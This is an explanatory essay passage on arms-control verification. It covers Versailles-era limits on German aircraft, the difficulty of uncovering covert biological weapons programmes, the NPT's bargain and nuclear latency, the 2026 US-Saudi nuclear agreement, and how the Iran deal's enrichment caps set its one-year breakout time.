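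When manufacture became legal again, the Allies needed a way to tell a civil aircraft from a military one. Their answer was the Nine Rules, most of which treated an aircraft as military if its performance exceeded a limit. The main limits were:

- a speed of 170 kilometres per hour at 2,000 metres
- a maximum altitude of 4,000 metres
- a load of 600 kilograms, including the crew
- for single-seat aircraft, an engine of 60 horsepower

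The rules also banned aircraft that could fly without a pilot. Factories had to be declared, and aircraft, pilots and student pilots had to be registered. An Allied Committee of Guarantee checked each design before a firm could build it.

These limits were proxy thresholds, and they badly hurt civil aviation. In 1920 engineers at Staaken, near Berlin, completed a four-engined, all-metal airliner that could carry up to 18 passengers. It flew at more than 200 kilometres per hour, nearly as fast as the best fighters at the time, so the Allies had it scrapped in 1922. They also ordered the destruction of wartime aircraft that Germans were using for mapping, although these had long been obsolete as weapons. According to a report preserved by Papers Past, a representative of German manufacturers complained in 1922 that there was not yet a sharp distinction between military and civil aircraft. He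 was largely right, although he clearly had an interest in saying so.

The limits also became outdated quickly. In March 1924 the German government asked for looser ones because aviation had progressed, and the Allied experts unanimously recommended some changes. Hansard's *German aviation restrictions* records the new limits that Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, reported to Parliament in 1925. The speed limit rose to only 180 kilometres per hour, but the permitted load rose by half, to 900 kilograms.

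German firms could avoid the limits by building abroad, and their government paid them to do it. Junkers opened factories in Russia and Sweden, and Dornier did the same in Switzerland and Italy. From 1925 to 1933 the German army also trained pilots in secret at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union. The Nine Rules did little to prevent either practice, because they regulated aircraft inside Germany.

The Allies lifted the performance limits in 1926, as relations with Germany improved. According to the Office of the Historian's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)*, Germany confirmed that it would have no air force, and over the next six years no more than 36 soldiers and sailors could hold pilot's licences. Germany still had to keep lists of factories, engines and pilots for the League of Nations. The Committee of Guarantee, which had checked the designs, was gone by September.

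Commercial flying then grew rapidly, and so did the number of people and factories that an air force could use. Erhard Milch, a director of the airline Luft Hansa, became Hermann Göring's deputy at the new Air Ministry in 1933. When the government announced the Luftwaffe in March 1935, the force already had more than 1,800 aircraft and 20,000 personnel, according to the RAF Museum's *The Rise of the Luftwaffe*.

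Historians are more cautious about gliding, which could grow freely because the limits applied to engines. Taylor (2019), in *Fledglings of the Third Reich*, studies the National Socialist Flyers Corps, which trained young men in gliding, radio and aircraft maintenance. She calls it a crucial supplier of keen recruits, but the training varied greatly in quality and the Luftwaffe did not recognise the Corps's pilot licences. The Corps also took its main form in 1937, when the Luftwaffe was no longer secret. Wartime Allied intelligence estimated that 8,000 of the 18,000 men in the Luftwaffe in 1939 had trained in the Corps. The total of 18,000 looks much too low if the Luftwaffe already had 20,000 people in 1935.

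Converted aircraft probably mattered less to the Luftwaffe than trained people. Germany turned the Junkers Ju 52 airliner into a bomber and used it in the Spanish Civil War, but it was slow and purpose-built designs soon replaced it. Most of the Luftwaffe's expansion came after Hitler took power in 1933 and spent heavily on it. Civil aviation gave him working factories and experienced crews to start with, though nobody can say how many years this saved.

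The Luftwaffe became fully known when Germany announced it, whereas it took a defector or an inspector to fully expose the biological programmes. Britain and France protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a larger navy than Versailles had permitted.

### What it took to find the programmes

Defectors told Western governments more about Biopreparat than years of spying had. But a defector knows only part of a compartmentalised programme, and Curveball's fabrications show the danger of relying on a single defector. The Sverdlovsk accident gave investigators physical evidence that officials could not entirely suppress, although that evidence led to only one laboratory.

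Supply records helped reveal Iraq's weapons programme because its imports far exceeded any plausible civilian need. They would have been less useful elsewhere. Biopreparat made most of the Soviet Union's biotechnology products, so it could have hidden very large purchases among its legitimate ones. Project Coast's assassins needed so little poison that it would not have shown up in a material balance. Inspection depended heavily on access. UNSCOM could insist on returning and asking again, while the visitors to Russia saw only what the Russian government agreed to show them.

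The three biological programmes are also a poor sample, because full accounts of them emerged only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Iraq had lost a war and apartheid had ended. A government that avoids such upheavals has a much better chance of keeping its programme secret. If, purely for illustration, a hidden programme had a 5% chance of exposure each year, it would have a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of staying hidden for fifteen years. Nobody knows the real probability, because programmes that were never found can't be counted.

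Present suspicions are therefore hard to judge. In the biological weapons section of its annual compliance report, the State Department (2025) discusses China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. It is firmest about North Korea, which it assesses to have "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). The department has also assessed since 2021 that Russia maintains an offensive programme. According to The Washington Times (2025), it described Chinese military research on germs and toxins with potential weapons uses, some of it assisted by AI, and complained that Beijing had not disclosed enough. It also said that Iran's research raised concerns about compliance.

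Twenty years earlier the department's list had also included Cuba and Syria, according to Arms Control Today. A country may drop off such a list because it has stopped its programme or because the original evidence was weak. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because the department publishes little of what it knows. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for this. Any of the four countries now on the list could have a programme larger than anyone outside suspects, as the Soviet Union did in 1980, or no programme at all, like Iraq in 2003.

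## How does the Non-Proliferation Treaty separate nuclear power from nuclear weapons?

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have a better chance of keeping track of these metals than of bacteria, because the metals don't multiply and making them takes specialised plants. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, relies on this tracking. Almost every country has joined the treaty. Members may run reactors and even make their own reactor fuel, with equipment that can also make bomb material, as long as inspectors can check where the material goes.

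### The bargain

UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, sorts countries by date. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Everyone else joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five articles contain most of the bargain:

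- **Article II:** non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices".
- **Article III:** they accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, meaning accounting, monitoring and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- **Article IV:** all parties have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can help others to develop it should do so.
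- **Article VI:** all parties promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, with no deadline for finishing.
- **Article X:** a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

The nuclear-armed states' first drafts of the treaty dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. According to a book review in Arms Control Today, Article IV, on peaceful uses, and Article VI, on disarmament, were added when other states joined the negotiations. The ban was therefore agreed partly in exchange for the permitted uses. The help with peaceful uses promised in Article IV also spreads much of the expertise that a weapons programme would need.

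### Where the line falls

Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to manufacture nuclear explosives, and safeguards are meant to detect whether material is moved from peaceful use into weapons. Most activities short of these are lawful. A non-nuclear-weapon state may own enrichment and reprocessing plants under inspection, although both can produce material for weapons as well as reactors. Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that splits most readily. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors, and the same kind of machine can raise it to the roughly 90% that weapon designers prefer. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or in a bomb.

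The treaty does not define "manufacture". In 1968 William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, told the Senate that enrichment under safeguards in a peaceful programme would not violate Article II, but that activities aimed at acquiring a bomb would tend to show a breach, even before anyone had assembled one. Whether materials and equipment are allowed therefore depends largely on their purpose, as it does for germs and poisons.

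The treaty bans non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear explosives for any purpose. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear blasts, but the drafters included such devices in the ban because they could also destroy a city. Article V promised non-nuclear-weapon states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at low cost, but no service to provide them ever developed.

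Safeguards begin with a state declaring its nuclear material. Inspectors then compare the state's records with what they weigh, sample and count. They also seal containers and install cameras to monitor the material between visits. UN inspectors used a similar method to account for Iraq's growth media, but it usually works better for uranium and plutonium because they have few civilian uses outside the nuclear industry.

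### Is there a right to enrich?

Article IV does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. According to the law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It*, the drafters deliberately left both out because naming them would have given every state legal authority to develop the whole fuel cycle. Governments have argued about the omission ever since. MP-IDSA's *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear* explains that Iran reads the "inalienable right" as covering every step of fuel production. The United States says the right depends on keeping the promise not to seek weapons. In the American account summarised in New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, a state should also be open enough about its activities to show peaceful intent, and undeclared facilities are a warning sign.

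Sokolski and Squassoni (2025) take a stricter view in *Actually, the NPT doesn’t guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel*, arguing that monitoring cannot detect diversion from fuel-making in time to prevent a bomb and that the treaty's negotiators never agreed on a right to make fuel. Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* takes the middle position that the treaty creates no explicit right to any particular technology but generally permits enrichment and reprocessing if they are not for weapons.

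This middle reading seems to fit the text best. The negotiators' failure to agree on a right to enrich uranium is not a prohibition, and Sokolski and Squassoni make a better case for changing policy than for reading a ban into Article IV. Still, the difference between a right and a permission matters in practice. If enrichment is only permitted, suppliers can refuse to sell the equipment, or ask a customer to give up enrichment in return for reactors, without denying it anything the treaty guarantees.

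### Latency, and Japan

A country has nuclear latency if it has not built a nuclear weapon but could do so fairly quickly. It can reach this point without breaking any rule, because the hardest part of making a simple bomb is usually getting the fissile material, and the treaty allows members to produce that material for civilian use.

Japan is the clearest example. It has enrichment and reprocessing technology, advanced industry and rockets that put satellites into orbit. In recent years it has owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium. Most of this is in Britain and France, which reprocessed Japanese fuel under contract, but more than eight tonnes are in Japan. The IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the stock in Japan would be enough for about a thousand. Plutonium from power reactors is harder to use than the kind weapon makers prefer, but it can explode.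 Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a weapon range from months to several years.

All of this is lawful. Japan accepts intrusive inspections, and the United States has consented in advance to Japan's reprocessing of fuel covered by their agreement, as Arms Control Today notes. Some Japanese officials also saw a strategic benefit. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper recommended that Japan not have nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to produce them.

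Large plants also make nuclear material harder to account for. Japan's long-delayed reprocessing plant at Rokkasho could separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% uncertainty in inspectors' measurements would amount to 80 kilograms a year, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also need cameras and automatic sampling equipment inside the plant, which can show that somebody has moved material even when the amount is too small to detect in the totals.

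### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

Political scientists disagree about how often countries use civilian nuclear help to build weapons. For *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and compared countries year by year, allowing for factors such as wealth and military disputes. Countries that received more help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that civilian help trains people and lowers the expected cost of a bomb, so leaders are more tempted to build one when a threat appears.

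Such a correlation could also arise because governments that already want a bomb sign reactor deals to prepare for one. Christoph Bluth and other critics challenged the causal claim in *International Security* in 2010. Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), attributed the risk to a narrower kind of help. He found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received weapon designs, bomb material, or enrichment or reprocessing plants. On his account, selling a power reactor is much less dangerous than selling the plant that makes or reprocesses its fuel.

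Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. Miller agrees that such programmes add technical ability, but thinks they also attract foreign scrutiny and give a government more to lose from sanctions. In the mid-1970s, for example, South Korea was pursuing a bomb and wanted a French reprocessing plant, but it also wanted American financing for power reactors, and it dropped the French deal under American pressure.

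Fuhrmann and Miller could both be largely right, because they measured different things. A cooperation agreement may involve a research reactor or a training course, which can teach scientists a great deal without making the country's electricity supply depend on other countries. Only about twenty countries have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, so reclassifying two or three of them might change the result of any of these studies.

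Latency may also be useful in bargaining without a bomb. Tristan Volpe, in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), uses historical cases to argue that a state can extract concessions by threatening to go nuclear, but only if its technology is advanced enough to make the threat believable and not so advanced that other governments doubt its promise to stop. The statistical evidence on deterrence is mixed. Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, in *Almost Nuclear* (2015), catalogued the world's enrichment and reprocessing plants since 1939 and found tentative signs that countries with them were less often targets in military disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), found much less benefit. If latency does bring influence, some governments have a reason to get close to having a bomb and stay there, even if they never intend to build one.

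### Three tests, two repairs

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and the United States had provided the reactor's heavy water on similar terms. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never signed the NPT, so Article II did not bind it, and it claimed to have kept its promises to the suppliers.

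The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common guidelines for nuclear sales. Members can refuse to sell to countries that never joined the treaty and so are not bound by it. But the guidelines are not binding, and in 2008 the group exempted India from its usual requirement that customers accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities.

Iraq was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, to check the material it had declared. Iraqi scientists were using other buildings at the same centre, and secret plants elsewhere, to try to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors learned the extent of this only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Their accounting of declared material had been broadly sound, but they had not been looking for a separate, hidden supply.

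The repair was the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that a state can add to its ordinary safeguards. Arms Control Today lists what it adds:

- access to places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines
- inspections at short notice anywhere on a nuclear site
- more information about research and imports
- environmental sampling over wide areas, which can pick up traces from undeclared plants

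The NPT does not require states to adopt the Additional Protocol, but 144 have ratified it. The protocol gives inspectors a better chance of finding a hidden plant, though they still need some clue about where to look.

In North Korea, inspectors detected the problem early. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. IAEA chemists soon found that samples from the country did not match its account of how much plutonium it had separated. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, after a deal with the United States had broken down, it revived the notice and claimed that the withdrawal needed only one more day to take effect. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

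Nobody has repaired Article X as the protocol repaired Article III. The other parties have never agreed whether North Korea's withdrawal was legally valid. Some suppliers use contracts as a partial substitute. American agreements require safeguards on exported material permanently, and let the United States demand its exports back if the buyer breaks its safeguards agreement or explodes a nuclear device. But a government willing to leave the treaty might also refuse to return the exports.

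### Nine nuclear-armed states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. There are now nine. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991.

The gap between today's nine nuclear-armed countries and the 25 Kennedy mentioned does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of a possibility, and forecasts at the time relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, including several that turned out not to want one. Countries with no interest in the bomb also found it easy to join, so a simple comparison of members and non-members would overstate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to correct for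 this using countries' behaviour towards other treaties to estimate how willing they were to make such commitments. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

Alliances and pressure also mattered. West Germany and Japan had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb of their own. The United States could also threaten to withdraw its protection, as it did when South Korea and Taiwan pursued weapons. Both had already signed the NPT, so signing alone did not stop them. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found statistical evidence that guarantees make allies less likely to seek the bomb.

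Pressure was probably the main reason for success in those hard cases, but the treaty made it easier to apply, because inspectors could produce evidence and Washington could ask a government to keep its own promise. The treaty may have mattered more for countries like Sweden, which had considered a bomb and decided against it, and could then trust somewhat more that others would not build one.

### The 2026 Review Conference

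Parties to the treaty meet about every five years to review it. The latest conference, held over four weeks in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the clearest obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian facilities that were under IAEA safeguards.

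Those attacks bear directly on the treaty's bargain, because a country that accepts inspectors expects some protection in return. The United States and others answered that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement.

The disarmament promise was also in trouble. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), by the director of the Arms Control Association, argues that none of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be meeting Article VI. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits for the first time since 1972. At the conference, the five states worked together to remove more specific commitments from the draft.

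The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". That may be too strong, because a failed conference leaves every obligation in force and the failures of 2015 and 2022 did not lead members to withdraw. But the parties would have to agree on any common reading of Articles IV and X at these conferences, and the next one is not until 2031.

### The American agreement with Saudi Arabia

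Before the United States exports reactors or nuclear fuel to a country, the two must have a "123 agreement", named after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) permanently renounced enrichment and reprocessing in the agreement it signed in 2009. Americans call these terms the gold standard.

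Saudi Arabia refused them for more than a decade. On 22 July 2026, it and the United States finished signing an agreement that lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium covered by the deal if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. The limit would be 5% at first and could rise to 20% after another study. President Trump has nevertheless said there will be no enrichment.

The agreement also omits the Additional Protocol. According to Arms Control Today, a bilateral arrangement instead gives IAEA inspectors short-notice access to sites where the two countries cooperate, but apparently not to undeclared sites elsewhere. This alarms critics because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. Critics also worry about the effect on other countries' agreements. The UAE's agreement lets it seek a revision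 if a neighbour gets better terms, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* warns that later customers may ask for the same terms as Saudi Arabia.

Supporters answer that the gold standard was never the norm for American agreements. Menton (2026) agrees in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* that only two of America's 26 agreements meet it, those with the UAE and Taiwan. The administration says the deal will bring work to American companies and keep China and Russia out of the Saudi programme. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has called the inspection terms satisfactory.

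The critics' case seems stronger on inspections than on enrichment. Enrichment requires a further American decision, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has said there is no reason for it in the near term. The weaker inspection terms would apply from the start, and they leave open the kind of gap that Iraq exploited. Menton points out that neither China nor Russia has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology, so it is unclear whether a rival would have offered Saudi Arabia more. Two side letters remain classified, so the public text does not settle everything.

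Congress can block the agreement only if both houses pass a resolution of disapproval, and they would need two-thirds majorities to override a veto. The review period ends in mid-December 2026. In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution from the Democrats Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that congressional aides expected a close result but doubted that opponents could override a veto. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, and they could still make the agreement difficult to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). Trump has added another obstacle by insisting that Saudi Arabia first establish relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the agreement's text.

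## Can a number serve as the line? Uranium enrichment caps and breakout time

The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no ceiling on uranium enrichment, so negotiators have sometimes agreed on one for a particular country, as the United States did in its 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia. The most ambitious attempt was the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which capped the enrichment level and set several other numerical limits.

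### Enrichment levels and separative work

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most reactor fuel is enriched to 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapon material to roughly 90%. The IAEA sets the threshold for highly enriched uranium between them, at 20%. This threshold has some basis in physics. The physicist John Holdren (2026) explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that a nuclear explosive becomes theoretically possible at about 20%, although it would need an impractically large mass.

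A country that enriches uranium to 3.67% for reactor fuel has already done most of the work of enriching it to 90%, even though 3.67 is only about 4% of 90. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. If a plant keeps all seven and removes only uranium-238, about 190 atoms remain at 3.67%, 35 at 20%, 12 at 60% and 8 at 90%. Making reactor fuel therefore removes more than 800 of the 992 atoms that must be removed to reach 90%.

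Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. The number of units needed is

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and starting material, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The answer depends only on these values, whatever machine does the separating.

In Holdren's example, making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes 19.7 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5%. Producing that fuel takes 143.6 units of enrichment work, and raising it to 93% takes another 58, so 71% of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%.

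The same formula gives the share of the work towards 90% that a country has completed by each enrichment level. The result depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. The middle column below assumes 0.3% at every stage. The last column assumes the later stages leave 0.7%, because the plant can reuse that waste as natural uranium.

| Enrichment level | Work done if all waste is at 0.3% | Work done if later waste is at 0.7% |
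|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 64% | 73% |
| 5% | 71% | 78% |
| 20% | 90% | 92% |
| 60% | 98% | 98% |

Enriching uranium to 3.67% therefore takes about two-thirds of the work on one assumption and nearly three-quarters on the other. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* also gives two-thirds for reactor-grade uranium. Some published figures for 60% are slightly higher than the table's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calculated that Iran had put about 55,330 units into its 60% stockpile and would need only 564 more, about 1% of the total, to reach 90%. That figure holds if the leftover uranium is still at about 20%, which saves effort but yields less weapon material.

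### The 2015 package

A 3.67% cap would do little by itself to keep a country far from a bomb, since a country with enough enriched uranium and centrifuges can do the remaining third of the work quickly. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union, therefore limited the enrichment level, the stockpile of enriched uranium and the number of centrifuges. In return, the other parties lifted many of their economic sanctions. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, published the technical terms in *Annex I*.

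| Commitment | Duration |
|---|---|
| Enrich with no more than 5,060 first-generation (IR-1) centrifuges | 10 years |
| Enrich to no more than 3.67% | 15 years |
| Hold no more than 300 kg of uranium gas at that level, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Enrich only at the Natanz site, with daily access for inspectors on request | 15 years |
| Let the IAEA track every centrifuge rotor tube | 20 years |
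| Let the IAEA track uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

These periods started in January 2016. Iran put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into monitored storage and had to sell or dilute nearly all of its enriched uranium. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Its promise not to work on computer models of nuclear explosions or on certain kinds of detonator had no expiry date.

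The negotiators also had to provide for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes and needs fuel enriched to nearly 20%. Iran could no longer make this fuel, so the other governments promised to supply uranium at 19.75% if Iran could not buy the fuel. They would send about five kilograms at a time, and only after inspectors had confirmed that Iran had used the previous batch in fuel or in targets for making isotopes. The reactor could then keep running without Iran ever holding much of the material that would shorten its path to a bomb.

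### Where the year came from

American negotiators aimed for a breakout time of one year, meaning that Iran would need a year to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two to three months, according to *3. Uranium*, a chapter in a guide by Harvard's Belfer Center. The usual benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%.

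A rough calculation gives a breakout time of one year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that one bomb's worth takes about 5,000 units of separative work, starting from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kilograms of gas contained about 200 kilograms of uranium, which already represented about 950 units, leaving about 4,050. Iran's first-generation centrifuges had averaged about 0.8 units a year each, so 5,060 of them would produce about 4,050 units in a year.

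The estimate comes out so neatly partly by luck. If each centrifuge produced a full separative work unit a year, the breakout time would fall to less than ten months. Shortly before the deal, Heinonen estimated seven to eight months for a rumoured version with 6,500 centrifuges and 500 kilograms of uranium gas, and said it was important to know what assumptions the US government was using.

The limits work only together, as one can see by relaxing them one at a time in the same calculation:

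- With as much 3.67% uranium as it wanted, Iran would have needed about five months.
- With all of its roughly 18,500 first-generation centrifuges running, it would have needed a little over three months.
- With the same 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%, it would have needed about six weeks.

Negotiators could also have traded one limit against another, allowing a larger stockpile but fewer centrifuges to keep the breakout time the same (Defense One, *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, 2020).

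The cap prevented Iran from having a real fuel industry. By Holdren's figures, a large power reactor needs about 146,000 units of separative work a year, and the permitted centrifuges could supply less than 3% of that. The cap did not interrupt Iran's electricity supply, because its only power reactor, at Bushehr, runs on Russian fuel. But a plant big enough to fuel one large reactor could instead enrich uranium for nearly thirty bombs a year. A one-year breakout time is therefore compatible with research and a small pilot plant, but not with a country making its own reactor fuel on a commercial scale. This seriously limits how well the Iranian numbers can be applied to other countries.

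### What the calculation left out

Critics objected most to the expiry dates. From the eleventh year, Iran could have begun replacing its old centrifuges with much more powerful ones. The Belfer guide gives conflicting estimates of the breakout time by year fifteen, some of two to three months and others of a few weeks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* notes that the deal limited stockpiles for longer than it limited enrichment capacity, even though a country with enough capacity can soon rebuild its stockpile.

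The deal's defenders replied that without it Iran could have installed those machines much sooner. Some of the monitoring would also have outlasted the caps, and Iran's promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build a bomb has no end date. These are good reasons to prefer the deal to no deal, but they do not explain what would have kept the breakout time from shrinking after January 2031.

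Critics also objected that the calculation covered only the sites Iran had declared. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) doubted that inspectors could rule out a hidden stock of centrifuges. This worry was reasonable, because Iran had built its Fordow plant in secret. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, American intelligence agencies thought that if Iran decided to build a bomb, it would probably use secret sites. The breakout estimate therefore described a route that Iran was less likely to take.

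The Iran nuclear deal addressed secret sites through monitoring rather than through the caps. Because inspectors tracked ore and rotor tubes, Iran would have had to hide a whole supply chain as well as a plant. Inspectors could also ask to visit an undeclared site. If Iran refused, the deal's participants would vote at the end of a procedure lasting up to 24 days. Traces of uranium are hard to remove in that time, though a workshop making non-nuclear parts would be easier to clean.

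Detection also takes up some of the year. Heinonen thought the IAEA would notice an open violation within about two weeks but might need three months or more of sampling and argument to confirm a concealed one.

The calculation also leaves out weaponisation, the work of turning the material into a bomb. Holdren reports estimates for this stage ranging from a month to a year, while according to a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020, Iran would need about two years to build a bomb if it decided to. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that ignoring this stage makes the danger seem more immediate than it is and may be used to justify a military strike. It also argues that a government is unlikely to risk a war to get a single untested weapon.

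Still, there is a decent reason to measure breakout time only until a country has enough enriched uranium for a bomb. It can make the other parts in small workshops that inspectors are unlikely to find, and can do so while the centrifuges are still running. Enrichment is the stage that outsiders have the best chance of observing.

One weakness of the measure is its endpoint of 90%. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) disputes the common claim that Iran would need uranium of that grade for a bomb, because 60% uranium can already explode. Holdren agrees, though he says such a weapon would be heavier or less powerful. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters*, the IAEA considers 41.7 kilograms of 60% uranium enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out. A breakout time measured to 90% therefore understates the danger from a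 country that holds several times this amount.

### From 3.67% to 60%

Iran largely kept to the limits while the other parties kept their commitments. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits, except for two small excesses of heavy water in 2016. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and began restoring sanctions. Iran stayed within the caps for another year, and in January 2019 the US director of national intelligence still put the breakout time at about twelve months.

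Iran then began breaking the limits one at a time, as *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) shows. In the summer of 2019 it exceeded the caps on enrichment level and stockpile, and that November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. In January 2020 it announced that it would no longer limit its centrifuges. It enriched uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's monitoring devices in June 2022.

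The early breaches were small. Enriching to 4.5% instead of 3.67% raised the completed share of the work only from 64% to 69%, and no government was likely to go to war over that. Heinonen had warned of a "creep-out", in which Iran would slowly widen what others tolerated, although he was thinking of the stockpile. But Iran breached the limits openly. It told the IAEA beforehand and said it would return to the limits if it got the sanctions relief it had been promised.

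The breakout estimates followed these changes fairly well. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, calculated a breakout time of 3.8 months for February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6. By May 2025 Lincy and Milhollin thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week. The estimate was no longer very useful by then, because a drop from a week to half a week makes little difference to a government trying to respond.

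For Iran's declared sites, the combined limits were a good measure of how fast the country could produce bomb material, much better than the enrichment percentage alone, but they were a poor guide to whether it wanted a bomb. In 2020, after the breakout time had fallen by more than half, the State Department still assessed that Iran was not doing the main work of designing a weapon.

The political bargain lasted less than three years. The caps failed because the United States left while Iran was complying, and Iran then had little reason to continue. Gaps in the wording and deception of the inspectors did not cause the failure, and a better-chosen percentage would not have prevented it. The expiry dates did contribute, since Trump gave them as one of his reasons for leaving, but permanent limits would probably have been harder for Iran to accept. Even if everyone had kept the deal, the cap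 on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026.

### Losing track of the uranium

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. An agreement reached in Cairo in September was supposed to restart inspections, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an Iranian outlet's text of a later IAEA report.

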